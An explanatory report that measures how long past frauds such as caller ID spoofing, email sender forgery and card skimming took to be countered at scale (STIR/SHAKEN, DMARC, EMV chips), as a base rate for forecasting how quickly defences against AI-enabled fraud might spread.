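# How long past frauds took to be countered at scale, and what that predicts for AI-enabled fraud

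## How the delay between a fraud and its defence is measured

Most large frauds exploit a system built for honest use, such as a telephone network, a bank card, an email service or a banknote. Criminals find a weakness, the fraud spreads, and the system's owners or the state try to fix it. The criminologist Ken Pease describes this pattern in The Engineer's *Crime fighters*. A firm designs a product with little thought of crime, suffers a "crime harvest", and then retrofits a solution that is usually only partial. One of his examples is the Penny Black, an early British postage stamp. Post offices cancelled it in red ink that dissolved in water, so Victorians washed their stamps and reused them. The Penny Red, cancelled in permanent black ink, soon replaced it.

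That repair was quick, probably in part because one organisation controlled both the stamp and the ink. Repairs to telephone networks, card systems and email need thousands of firms to act, and some have taken decades. How long they take now matters to anyone forecasting AI-enabled fraud, meaning fraud in which generated text, voice, images, video or automated agents do work that a person did before. The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was the first to give such fraud its own section. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* (2026) reports 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses, about 4% of total losses. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the bureau thinks this may be an understatement, which is plausible because victims cannot always tell that a voice was synthetic.

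A forecaster needs two durations. The first is the time between a capability's first appearance in leading AI models and its wide availability. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, called this period the "adaptation buffer", because society can use it to prepare. Toner was writing about cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the idea also applies to fraud. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the gap for hacking skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI warns against applying the figure to other skills, so it is at best a hint about voice cloning.

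The other duration is the time a defence needs to spread, for which past frauds offer evidence. The two are easy to confuse. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of when developers should release open-weight models, treats the gap between release dates, the time a given actor needs to find a substitute, and the protection in place as separate quantities. The adaptation buffer ends roughly when the fraud begins in earnest. If the buffer lasts months and the defence takes years to spread, most of the adapting happens while criminals are already committing the fraud.

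### Five dates

A fraud vector is a technical or social route by which a fraud reaches its victim, such as a forged caller number. The table defines five separate dates in the history of a vector and its defence, and fills them in for an invented fraud in which criminals send text messages that appear to come from a parcel company.

| Date | Definition | Invented example | Years since emergence |
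|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Ordinary criminals can use the technique | 2000: a cheap kit for forging sender names goes on sale | 0 |
| Workable defence | Somebody has specified a countermeasure, or put it on sale, in a form others can adopt | 2003: an industry group publishes a method for checking sender names | 3 |
| Forcing date | A law, a network rule or a shift of liability makes the defence compulsory or costly to refuse | 2008: a regulator starts to fine networks that do not check | 8 |
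| Half coverage | The defence, switched on and working, covers half of the relevant traffic | 2010: half of all texts pass through networks that check names and block forgeries | 10 |
| Measured effect | Data show the targeted fraud falling | 2020: losses to forged parcel texts start to decline | 20 |

An engineer could say that the same defence took 3 years, a regulator 10, and a victims' charity 20, and all of them would be right because they are measuring between different points. A lag therefore needs a stated start and end. In this report, a lag starts when the fraud emerges unless another start is given.

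Emergence is the hardest date to fix, because the first documented case is often a researcher's demonstration or the work of one skilled gang, years before the technique is cheap. If a single gang had forged parcel texts in 1996, every lag in the table would grow by four years. The same problem affects *Reaction to New Security Threat Class* (Elovici and Rokach, 2014), which dates the response to five kinds of computer attack. It takes the first mention of each threat as its start and the first patent application as a sign that industry had responded, and it estimates that two to three years pass with no effective product on the market. For phishing, the use of fake messages to extract passwords, the paper's text puts the first report in 1996, but its table puts it in 1987. The first patent application came in 2004, so the lag is either 8 or 17 years. The estimate also ends at about the time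 a workable defence appears, so it leaves out the time that firms need to adopt it.

Half coverage is a convention, but it has precedent in research on how inventions spread. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) measured how quickly 18 products spread through the United States from market entry to 10% of potential users, from 10% to 30%, and from 30% to 50%.

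Some defences spread widely but have no measured effect, because no data show the fraud falling. In other cases the targeted fraud falls but total losses hardly change, because criminals move to an undefended route, a shift criminologists call displacement.

### How a digital signature proves who sent a message

Three of the defences discussed below, for phone calls, bank cards and email, rest on digital signatures. The sender holds two linked numbers, or keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. To sign a message, the sender's computer boils the message down to a short number and combines that number with the secret key. The result is the signature, and it travels with the message. Anyone can then use the public key to check that message and signature belong together. A toy version of RSA, a widely used scheme, shows the arithmetic. Let the public key be the pair 3 and 33, the secret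 key 7, and the message's number 4. The signer raises 4 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. The receiver raises 16 to the third power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches. If a forger alters the message so that its number becomes 5, the old signature no longer fits, and without the secret key the forger has to search for a new one. That is easy with 33 and hopeless, by any method publicly known, with a number hundreds of digits long. The check proves that the holder of the secret key signed this exact message. The receiver still needs a trustworthy directory or authority to learn whose key it is, and a crook can sign messages too. (Chip cards also use a related method, in which the card and the bank share one secret key.)

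### What counts as deployed

A defence can be published, installed, switched on or enforced, and people use "deployed" for all four. With chip cards, an industry body publishes the specification, and a shop installs a terminal with a chip slot. The defence is switched on when the shop's software starts accepting chips. Until then, customers keep swiping the magnetic stripe. The defence is enforced only when the terminal refuses a swipe from a card that has a chip. In general, a defence is enforced when it blocks or diverts the fraud rather than only recording it.

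Email shows how far apart these conditions can be. DMARC is a standard that lets the owner of an internet domain (the part of an email address after the @ sign) ask mail services to handle messages in a certain way if they claim to come from the domain but fail an authenticity check. The owner can ask them to do nothing, treat the message as suspicious, or refuse it. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) examined 129 organisations in March 2026 and found that 29% had no DMARC record and 31% had one that asked for no action. The sector had therefore passed half coverage if measured by published records (71%), but not if measured by requests for action (40%). Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, found a similar gap among the million most popular domains. In July 2026, 458,467 of them published a record, and 46.9% of those asked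 for enforcement. The most common record, identical on 58,064 domains, stated only the do-nothing policy.

Even with the strictest policy, a domain's owner can only ask receiving services to refuse forged mail. In one test in *Forward Pass* (2023), the receiving service put a message with a forged state.gov address in the spam folder, although the US State Department had asked receivers to refuse such mail. That still counts as diverting the fraud, but the study also found that attackers could combine this leniency with email forwarding and users' own lists of trusted senders to forge mail from thousands of popular domains with a refusal policy.

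Firms stop short of blocking partly because it can also stop lawful activity. A phone company cannot refuse every call whose displayed number differs from the line it came from. The US telecoms regulator, the FCC (2026), gives the lawful example of a business that shows its main number on calls from its other lines.

Coverage also depends on the total it is measured against, which can determine whether a defence has passed the halfway mark. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) reports a January 2017 scan of SPF, an older standard by which a domain lists the servers that may send its mail. Of the million most popular domains, 47.7% had an SPF record, compared with 56.4% of the 818,682 of those that could receive mail.

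The spread is wider for DMARC. DMARCguard (2026), a vendor that compares the competing studies, lists one in which 14.9% of 73.3 million domains had a record and another in which 52.1% of the top 1.8 million had a valid one. In a third, which counted messages, 88.99% passed the check. These figures are compatible because popular domains adopt DMARC more often than obscure ones, and a few large senders account for much of the mail. Chenard (2026), in *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*, scanned a shorter and more select list in August 2026 and found that 58.1% had a record, 64.0% of which set an enforcement policy. About 37% of all the domains scanned therefore had such a policy, compared with about 22% on Berezin's longer list, though Berezin also used a stricter test and counted only policies that cover all of a domain's mail.

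Counting firms, users or traffic can give very different figures for how widely a defence has been adopted. In a country with 100 phone companies, for example, four might serve 80% of customers. If only those four adopt a defence, 4% of firms and 80% of customers have it. But the defence works only when the caller's company signs the call and the recipient's company checks it. If customers call one another without regard to company, it covers 64% of calls (80% of 80%).

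Real figures for American phone calls show a similar split. US phone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to sign calls and vouch for the caller's number. GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026) summarises figures from the network firm TNS, which show signatures on 85% of the traffic that the largest carriers exchanged in 2025 and on 17.5% of the traffic between smaller ones. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) records that 54.8% of calls across one software vendor's customers arrived signed that month, but only 33.8% of calls carried the top grade, in which the signing company vouches fully for the caller's right to the number. Share of traffic is the best measure of protection, because calls, messages and payments are what reach the victim. But a traffic average makes the defence look stronger than it is, because criminals choose where to place their calls,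 and TNS says that they hide their campaigns among the smaller carriers.

### Base rates and unfinished cases

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky found that people who predict from the details of their own plan tend to be too optimistic about how long it will take. They recommended looking first at how similar projects had turned out. These similar past cases are called the reference class, and the base rate is how often or how fast the event happened among them.

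Suppose five past defences are on record. Four reached half coverage after 4, 6, 9 and 12 years. The fifth has been spreading for 15 years without reaching it, so its lag is known only to exceed 15 years. Statisticians call such a case censored. Counting all five, three reached half coverage within ten years, a base rate of 60%, and the median lag is 9 years. If the censored case is left out, the base rate rises to 75% and the median falls to 7.5 years. Leaving out unfinished cases makes defences look faster than they are, because the slow ones are the most likely to be unfinished.

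A younger unfinished case is harder to use. If the fifth defence had been spreading for only 5 years, it might still reach half coverage within 10, so it would be wrong to count it as either a failure or a success. Survival estimates, which are also used in medical trials where some patients are still alive at the end, include such a case only for the years it has completed.

The choice of reference class can matter more than the arithmetic. If, for example, a single company ran the whole system in the two fastest of five cases, and the other three needed many firms to cooperate, the two groups give different forecasts. The three cases that needed cooperation took 9 years, 12 years and more than 15 to reach half coverage, so a new fraud of that kind has a one in three chance of being half covered within ten years. For a fraud on a single company's system, the record is two out of two. Calculation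 can't settle which class a voice-cloning scam belongs to, because the call crosses several phone networks and the payment leaves through a bank, but the voice may come from one company's software.

### The six cases

Spoofed caller ID, skimmed bank cards and forged email senders are the standard examples of slow defence. Their dates are comparatively easy to find because regulators, card networks and researchers have tracked them for years. In each case, many independent firms had to act, and the firm that paid for the defence was often not the one that suffered from the fraud. The criminologists Clarke and Newman argue that this second feature matters a great deal. In their introduction to a volume on designing crime out of products, they write that manufacturers have resisted changing a product when the crime does not harm them directly, and they give car theft as an example. A reference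 class made up only of such cases would be biased towards long lags.

The other three cases differ in who ran the system, who bore the loss and whether anyone foresaw the threat. In the 1990s, fraudsters in the United States cloned mobile phones so that their calls were charged to a stranger's bill. The phone companies ran the networks and bore the loss, which Clarke and Newman put at more than $800 million in 1995, and they virtually eliminated the fraud with little sign of displacement. With colour-copied banknotes, the issuer controls the design, whoever is left holding the fake bears the loss, and officials worried about copiers before the machines were good enough to pose a serious threat. When victims are tricked into making payments, the payment system works as designed, the customer authorises the transfer, and for years customers bore most of the loss.

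These six frauds are not a random sample, and nobody has a complete list of frauds to sample from. Clarke and Newman note that researchers have evaluated relatively few product changes and that most published evaluations report success, so defences that failed without attracting attention are probably missing from the literature and from these six. Six cases are also too few for a reliable regression, the standard statistical test of whether two variables move together, which needs at least about 10 to 15 cases according to the study of 18 products.

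## Caller ID spoofing and signed phone calls (STIR/SHAKEN)

When American phone companies began to sell caller ID in the late 1980s, few organisations could put a call onto the network. A household's local switch identified the calling line and sent that line's number with the call in a data field. Each switch along the way copied the field, and the last one passed it to the recipient's display. The switches had no way to check the number, but this was safe enough while it came from a phone company's own records.

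Business lines were the exception because a firm with 300 desks usually ran its own exchange, which set the displayed number so that a call from any desk could show the firm's main number. Some phone companies checked that the number belonged to the customer, but many did not. Anyone who rented a line from a company that didn't check, and could program the exchange, could display any number. The cost and skill required limited spoofing to firms and determined hobbyists.

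In September 2004 a website called Star38 removed both obstacles. A customer typed in the number to call and the number to display, and the site connected the call. The company marketed it to debt collectors and private investigators. Its founder soon put it up for sale, but imitators offered the same service to the general public. Internet calling then made spoofing almost free. Under the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), a 2002 standard for setting up calls over the internet, the caller's number is text that the caller's own software can write. A fraudster abroad with a computer and an account at a lenient carrier could dial thousands of Americans and show each one a number from their own town.

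September 2004 is therefore a reasonable date for the emergence of caller ID spoofing. Businesses could spoof before then, and a date in the 1990s is arguable, but ordinary criminals could not easily do it until someone sold it as a service.

### The ban, the standard and the mandate

Congress first tried a ban. The House passed a bill against spoofing in 2006, but the Senate did not, and the Truth in Caller ID Act became law only in December 2010. According to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller* (2025), the act prohibits knowingly sending misleading caller ID in order to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The act made callers liable but did not change the phone network.

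That did little to deter callers who could not be found or did not pay. In 2024 the FCC issued a single fine, of $6 million, for robocall and spoofing offences, and neither the commission nor the Attorney General collected any money that year. Between August 2018 and December 2024 the commission referred ten cases of unpaid fines to the Justice Department.

In 2006 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published a method for signing the caller's identity in a SIP call. Equipment at the border between two carriers' networks routinely rewrites parts of a call's set-up message, including some that the signature covered, so ordinary handling broke the signature. The method also didn't settle who had the authority to vouch for a phone number. The IETF formed a new working group, STIR, in 2013, and in February 2018 it published a replacement,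 RFC 8224, which signs only a few facts about the call. ATIS, an industry body, and the SIP Forum wrote SHAKEN, the rules by which carriers apply the standard. Because the 2006 method could not be used at scale, 2018 is the better date for a workable defence.

The TRACED Act of December 2019 directed the FCC to make carriers use the standard to sign and check calls on the internet-based parts of their networks by 30 June 2021. It also extended the time the FCC has to pursue a spoofer from two years to four.

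The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025) lists the groups of carriers that got more time to implement STIR/SHAKEN. Carriers with 100,000 lines or fewer had until 30 June 2023. The FCC reasonably argued that signing cost a lot relative to their revenue, that few vendors served them, that prices would probably fall, and that they had few of the country's subscribers. But their share of subscribers was a poor guide to their share of fraud. In 2021 the FCC concluded that small carriers without their own network facilities were likely sources of illegal robocalls, and it brought their deadline forward to June 2022.

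The original mandate also left out gateway carriers, which bring calls from abroad into the American network, and intermediate carriers, which pass on calls that started elsewhere. According to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), the commission extended the signing duty to gateway carriers in a 2022 order and to the first intermediate carrier on a call's path in a 2023 order. Only two hardship extensions remained at the end of 2025, one for small satellite carriers and one for carriers that cannot obtain the credentials for signing. Neither accounts for much traffic. The TRACED Act itself leaves a much larger gap, because it exempts the parts of a network that do not use internet technology for as long as they remain in service.

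### One call from end to end

Suppose a dental clinic in Ohio calls a patient who uses a different carrier. The sequence, as the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) and the underlying standards describe it, runs like this:

1. The clinic's carrier receives the call and checks what it knows about the customer and the number.
2. It writes a short token containing the clinic's number, the patient's number, the time, and a grade of A, B or C, called the attestation.
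3. It signs the token with its secret key and puts the result in the header of the SIP message that sets up the call, together with the address of a certificate that holds its public key.
4. Any intermediate carriers pass the header along unchanged.
5. The patient's carrier fetches the certificate, checks the signature, and compares the number in the token with the number on the call.
6. It can then show a tick mark on the patient's phone, or feed the result into the software that labels or blocks suspect calls.

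The token includes the time and the patient's number so that a fraudster can't copy the header from one genuine call and attach it to others.

| Attestation | What the signing carrier vouches for | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call onto the internet-based network, can identify the customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number | The clinic uses a number that its own carrier assigned |
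| B (partial) | It put the call onto the network and can identify the customer, but has not verified the number | The clinic bought its number from another carrier |
| C (gateway) | Nothing about the caller | A gateway carrier passes on a call from abroad |

A grade of B or C means that the signing carrier cannot rule out spoofing, not that the caller has spoofed the number. An A grade concerns only the number, so a fraudster who calls from their own line should receive one.

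The recipient needs to know whose key signed the call. An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority, sets the policy. A contractor, iconectiv, admits carriers and gives each a token, which the carrier presents to one of 11 approved certification authorities to get its certificates. Certificates expire, so carriers have to keep renewing them, and in principle the Governance Authority can expel a dishonest carrier by revoking its token. Even so, the FCC wrote in May 2026 that many bad carriers remained.

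### Signatures that vanish on the way

The signature travels in the header of a SIP message. Older switching equipment, which many smaller carriers still run, uses a different signalling system that cannot carry that header. A call that crosses even one old link before returning to an internet-based network keeps its number but loses its signature, so the recipient's carrier cannot tell it from a call that was never signed.

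It doesn't take many old links to do a lot of damage. Suppose that a call passes through three hand-offs between carriers, and that one hand-off in five uses old equipment. The chance that the signature survives is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, even if every originating carrier signs every call. (These numbers are invented; nobody publishes the real share of old links.)

Carriers regard the loss of signatures on old, non-IP links as the main defect of call signing. When the FCC asked for comments on how well signing worked, eight filers raised old links and five raised undeserved A grades, according to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*. In *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN*, the Cloud Communications Alliance, a trade group for internet-calling firms, calls old links a leading cause of unsigned calls. In 2025 the FCC proposed giving the owners of such networks two years to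 upgrade or to adopt one of several ways of carrying the signature around the old equipment. Some stripping is deliberate, since a carrier with something to hide can choose a path that includes an old link. The FCC's draft proposals of May 2026, summarised in its *Enhancing STIR-SHAKEN to Combat Illegal Robocalls* (2026), include a ban on deliberately routing calls this way.

### Undeserved A grades

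The carrier that grades a call also earns money from it. The best-known case dates from January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary, when voters received calls in which a synthetic imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. The caller ID showed the number of a local political operative who had nothing to do with the calls. Lingo Telecom gave 3,978 of them A grades, relying only on its customer's assurance that the customer had a right to the numbers. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that the law on robocalls covers AI-generated voices, and later that year it reached a settlement with Lingo and fined the organiser $6 million.

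The problem extended beyond Lingo. The FCC cites an American Bankers Association analysis of 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half carried an A or a B. TNS (2026), which sells call analytics to carriers, found an A on 17% of confirmed spoofed calls in its half-year report. Its data for the first half of 2025 show that some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8% of calls from invalid numbers, which no caller can have a right to use, and smaller carriers gave an A to 57%. TNS now puts the overall share of invalid-number calls with an A at roughly 1.6%. Either signing improved greatly within a year or TNS changed what it counts, and the 17% makes such an improvement hard to believe.

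Some of this is honest confusion. A clinic may buy its number from one carrier and place its calls through another, which has no record of the purchase. Or it may buy its service from a reseller who bought it from another reseller, so the carrier signing the call doesn't know the clinic. The FCC thinks the rules are too vague about how a carrier may fill these gaps.

Incentives explain the rest, because carriers earn money by the volume of calls they carry. ZipDX, a conference-call firm whose chief executive campaigns against robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed, and 45 for 90%. The commission's database of carriers had 10,872 entries in April 2026. If ZipDX's sample is at all representative, most illegal calls pass through fewer than one carrier in 200. The other carriers know, or could find out, which ones these are, but they still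 accept the calls.

The grades still give some indication of whether a call is a robocall. In August 2026 the software vendor TransNexus classed 1.6% of A-level calls as robocalls, against 3.8% of B-level and 7.8% of C-level calls. But among the ten signers with the highest share of robocalls, 71% of all calls carried an A, so anyone who relies on the A alone will also trust the worst carriers. A signature also identifies the company that vouched for the call. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* found that many of the calls traced that year by the ITG, the industry group that traces suspect calls to their source, had untrustworthy signatures. TransNexus advises judging carriers by their record.

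### Coverage

The two sets of figures for signed traffic in Section 1 measure different things. TNS counts calls that carriers exchange with one another. Its newest report puts the signed share at about 85% for the seven largest carriers, up one point from a year earlier, and at around 20% for the rest. The smaller carriers have made no visible progress. TMCnet's *Robocalls Aren't Going Away* (2025) put their share at 21% in early 2025, and TNS put it at 17.5% for the full year.

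TransNexus counts calls as they arrive at its customers' networks, after any old links have done their damage. Its customers number in the hundreds, so most of them must be smaller carriers. The share of arriving calls that still had a signature was:

| Month | Calls arriving with a signature |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 49.3% |
| July 2025 | 38.2% |
| September 2025 | 38.0% |
| December 2025 | 44.4% |
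| February 2026 | 44.5% |
| August 2026 | 54.8% |

The share of calls arriving with signatures fell for most of a year, more than three years after the mandate began. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2025* (2025) recorded this "steady decline" alongside a strong rise in the number of carriers taking part. That would make sense if the volume of traffic over old links affects coverage more than the number of participating carriers does.

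The recovery is harder to explain. It began around the time a new FCC rule took effect, on 18 September 2025. The rule requires records when a carrier hires another firm to sign its calls, and a carrier with a duty to sign must now use its own certificate (FCC, 2025). That may have pushed some laggards into signing. Part of the rise may also come from a change in the sample. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* drew on "well over a hundred" carriers, and the August 2026 edition drew on "hundreds". If the added carriers were better connected than the existing ones, the average would rise even if the network had not changed. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026* (2026) still showed a dip that month, so nearly all of the gain since December came between March and July.

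TNS sells analytics and branded calling, and TransNexus sells signing and robocall-blocking software, so both benefit if carriers believe the work is unfinished. Their descriptions of the problem call for more caution than their percentages, because the two firms compete and their figures are consistent with each other. But no public body publishes a count to check those figures against.

### Spoofing, robocalls and losses

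Call signing is meant to counter forged numbers. It has no direct effect on robocalls from real numbers or on what callers say once someone answers. Consumer complaints to the FCC can be used to roughly separate these problems because the commission counts each category separately, though one complaint can fall into several.

| Year | Spoofed caller ID | Prerecorded or autodialled calls, and junk faxes | Sales calls to numbers on the Do Not Call list |
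|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 53,763 | 38,657 | 92,043 |
| 2021 | 57,075 | 46,189 | 97,677 |
| 2022 | 39,744 | 39,436 | 70,753 |
| 2023 | 31,594 | 31,042 | 57,917 |
| 2024 | 29,180 | 33,137 | 73,028 |

Spoofing complaints fell by 49% between 2021, the year of the mandate, and 2024, while the other two categories fell by 28% and 25%. In 2024 alone, spoofing complaints fell by 8%, but the other two categories rose by 7% and 26%. This is what one would expect if signing had made forged numbers less useful but had not affected the other categories.

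The evidence that signing reduced spoofing is still weak. People who get a call from an unfamiliar number usually cannot tell whether the caller forged it, and complaints may have fallen because people tired of making them. Other measures arrived at the same time as signing, including the tracing of suspect calls and a rule that carriers must refuse traffic from any company missing from the FCC's database. Complaints also began to fall in 2022, when most calls probably still arrived unsigned, judging by TransNexus's later figures. Either signing among the largest carriers was enough to change criminals' behaviour, or something else caused much of the fall.

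TMCnet reports 18.9 billion robocalls in the first four months of 2025, nearly 12% more than in the same period of 2024. Counts like this normally include lawful calls such as pharmacy reminders, so they don't measure how much fraud there is.

NCLC's *January 5, 2026 — Comments* (2026), which the National Consumer Law Center filed with two other consumer groups, warns that calls with an A grade are not always safe because callers can rent phone numbers for temporary use. A swindler calling from a legally rented local number isn't spoofing, so the call passes every check. The FCC (2025) similarly said in December 2025 that robocallers were getting round signing through internet-calling firms that had access to numbers, and it tightened the conditions for that access. This is displacement in the sense used in section 1, and it fits the complaint figures, although nobody has measured how many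 callers switched.

As for money, neither the complaint counts nor the vendors' figures measure what victims lost. Whether signing has reduced losses at all is unknown.

### The argument over blocking

The TRACED Act requires the FCC to report every three years on how well signing works. In its first report, in 2022, the commission found signing effective when carriers implement it properly, according to INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), a joint filing by two trade associations. That finding was about whether signing authenticates caller ID, not whether illegal calls had become rarer. In its second report, in December 2025, the commission acknowledged the problem of undeserved grades. It said the signatures were, for now, mainly useful as input to the analytics software that carriers use to decide which calls to block or label as spam. In May 2026, Commissioner Olivia Trusty said that adherence had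 been inconsistent and that the uneven results had undermined trust in verified calls (FCC, 2026).

So the FCC's position is that the mechanism is sound and the carriers are the problem. The National Consumer Law Center accepts much of that diagnosis, but in comments that the FCC cites, it argues for strong rules that make every carrier on a call's path know its traffic and block calls of unknown legality before they reach anybody. Under current rules, signing mostly creates a record of the call. A carrier that finds no signature, or only a C-level attestation, may put the call through, and usually does.

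The main question about a blocking rule is how many honest calls it would stop. Among TransNexus's customers, 54.8% of calls arrived signed in August 2026, so a carrier that refused every unsigned call would have refused 45% of its traffic, most of it presumably lawful. Callers on old rural networks would be affected first. Grading signed calls can also harm lawful callers. Convo, which provides video interpreting for deaf callers, told the FCC that its users' calls may receive a C, and that carriers might then block them or mark them as spam. But a defence that never blocks anything gives the worst carriers no reason to change, and five years of mandatory signing have not made them change.

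In May 2026 the FCC moved partway towards the critics' position, proposing that carriers refuse unsigned calls on internet-based networks and that intermediate carriers sign any call that reaches them unsigned from an older network. This would let lawful calls from older networks through, but the carrier adding the signature would know nothing about the caller, so the signature would probably merit no more than a C. Carriers would also have to collect and verify set information about each company that sends them traffic, monitor its calls, and cut it off if it is a likely source of illegal ones. These duties would start no earlier than 12 months after a final rule is published. Other proposals would write the A, B and C criteria into the FCC's own rules and require the governance authority to report quarterly on its enforcement.

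The FCC had issued no final rule by July, when it published further proposals about its database of carriers and still referred to the May measures as proposed. In September it proposed a scorecard of how well each carrier deals with robocalls (Keith, 2026, *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance*). An October 2025 proposal covers call branding, the display of a caller's verified name. It would require a carrier that shows customers that a call has an A grade to also show who is calling (TLP, 2025, *FCC Releases Adopted FNPRM and Public Notice Proposing to Enhance Robocall Protections*). TNS objected that the commission should fix the A grade first.

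In the meantime, the FCC has expelled particular companies. In November 2026 it cut off eight carriers that had ignored requests to trace illegal calls, and gave all other carriers two days from 13 November to stop accepting their traffic (Telecompaper, *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations*, 2026). On 19 November it voted to bar several Chinese telecoms firms from direct access to American numbers (Phillips, *Fed up with robocalls?*, 2026). These measures are real enforcement, since the calls stop. But eight is a small number out of more than 11,000 companies, and a banned owner can try to come back under another name, a problem the July proposals address.

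### The five dates

The table below counts from September 2004. For half coverage, it uses TransNexus's count of calls that arrive with any signature, because the person who picks up the phone is affected by whether the signature arrives. Counting only A grades, coverage was 33.8% in August 2026, so it has not yet reached half and the lag is more than 22 years. Among the seven largest carriers, more than half of traffic was signed by early 2025 at the latest. For measured effect, the table uses the fall in spoofing complaints, with the doubts already given.

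| Date | Event | Years since emergence |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | September 2004: Star38 sells spoofing through a website | 0 |
| Workable defence | February 2018: the IETF publishes RFC 8224 | 13 |
| Forcing date | 30 June 2021: the signing mandate takes effect (2022 or 2023 for small carriers) | 17 |
| Half coverage | Between March and July 2026: most calls reach TransNexus's customers with a signature | 22 |
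| Measured effect | 2022: complaints about spoofing start to fall; no fall in robocalls, and no data on losses | 17 to 18 |

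## Card skimming and chip cards (EMV)

The magnetic stripe on a bank card has much the same weakness as an unsigned phone number, because the receiver cannot tell the original from a copy. The stripe holds the account number, the cardholder's name, the expiry date and a short verification code. The card's issuer, usually a bank, calculates the code with a secret key, so a criminal who knows only the account number can't work it out. But the code never changes, and any device that reads the stripe captures it with the rest of the data.

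Copying a card in this way is called skimming. Sullivan's *The U.S. Adoption of Computer-Chip Payment Cards* explains that it takes little equipment. A thief hides a reader in a cash machine or fuel pump, collects the data from each card used there, and writes it onto the stripe of another card. Prepaid gift cards work well for this because they carry no name for a cashier to check. If the payment needs a PIN, the thief also fits a small camera or a false keypad. In 2010 Las Vegas police arrested a suspect whose devices on fuel pumps had allegedly captured data from more than 13,000 cards, leading to over $500,000 of fraud. Criminals can also get stripe data in bulk by breaking into the computers of a shop or a payment processor. One such breach in 2009 exposed 130 million cards.

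### A new code for every payment

EMV is a common standard for cards with a computer chip. It takes its name from Europay, Mastercard and Visa, the card companies that established it in 1994. The chip contains a secret key, which the issuer also holds and which never leaves the card. A payment then runs like this:

1. The shop's terminal sends the chip the details of the payment.
2. The chip adds a serial number, which goes up with every payment, and uses its key to turn all of this into a one-time code.
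3. The terminal sends the code to the issuer with the account number and the amount.
4. The issuer repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. It approves the payment only if the codes match and nobody has used that serial number before.

Suppose a thief records everything that passes between card and terminal in payment number 57. Sending the same data again fails because the issuer has already seen number 57. Changing the number to 58 also fails because the old code doesn't match it and the thief doesn't have the key needed to calculate a new one.

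The chip's code shows that the card is genuine, and the PIN separately shows that the person holding it is probably its owner. A country can adopt chips without PINs, as the United States mostly did.

Chip cards kept their magnetic stripes so that they would work in shops without chip terminals. A skimmer can still copy the stripe and use the copy wherever a terminal accepts a swipe. British issuers tried to limit this by adding a marker to the stripe so that chip terminals could detect that the card should have a chip. The marker doesn't help at terminals without a chip reader, or at those that allow a swipe when the chip seems broken.

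Criminals and researchers have found weaknesses in the chips too. When a terminal approves a payment without contacting the issuer, it has to check that the card is genuine. Early French cards used fixed data for this check, and Sullivan reports that criminals learned to program "Yes" cards, which passed some checks with any PIN. Between 2005 and 2008, French banks replaced the fixed data with chips that generate a new proof of authenticity for each transaction, and counterfeit fraud fell substantially in 2006. In 2010, computer scientists at Cambridge demonstrated another attack, in which a device between a stolen card and the terminal makes the terminal accept a wrong PIN. Sullivan, writing in 2013, knew of no use of such attacks outside demonstrations, though forensic researchers later described a French gang that had used this one. The attack requires the genuine chip, so it works with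 stolen cards but not with skimmed data.

### When skimming became common

Skimming has no clear starting date, partly because early statistics counted copied and stolen cards together. In France, fraud reached 0.27% of card spending by 1987, according to *Chip-and-PIN* (King, 2012), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, but stolen cards may account for much of that. The British record is clearer. Counterfeit cards caused more than a quarter of card fraud there in 2004, or about £130 million, calculated from King's figures. The banks' trade body had already decided in 2002 to replace the magnetic stripe nationally.

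American banks noticed the problem later. In surveys that Sullivan summarises, they attributed 15% of their losses from stolen card data to skimming in 2008 and 35% in 2010. Counterfeit cards accounted for 29% of fraud on debit cards used with a signature in 2006 and 41% in 2010.

By these figures, skimming was common in Britain by about 2002 and in the United States by 2008. But a stripe encoder that worked in London also worked in New York, so American criminals could have skimmed cards as early as British ones. The lags below therefore start in 2002 for both countries, and in 1987 for France. These start dates are late estimates, so the lags are minimums. If copying already caused most of the French fraud in 1987, criminals elsewhere could probably have copied cards then too, and the British and American lags would each be 15 years longer.

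### France and Britain

French banks issued their first chip cards in 1986, eight years before the EMV standard existed. King's 2012 study reported that every French bank card carried a chip by 1992, but in *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (2019), King wrote that all French banks were issuing them by 1994. The fraud rate in 1995 was 0.03%, a ninth of its 1987 level. France moved to EMV between 2002 and 2006.

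Britain had a stronger motive than most countries to adopt chip cards, because its shops often approved payments offline. In 2004, card fraud there was 0.14% of spending, nearly three times the American rate of 0.05%. After trials in the 1990s, the trade body APACS chose a national rollout called "chip and PIN", which began in October 2003 with a target date of February 2006.

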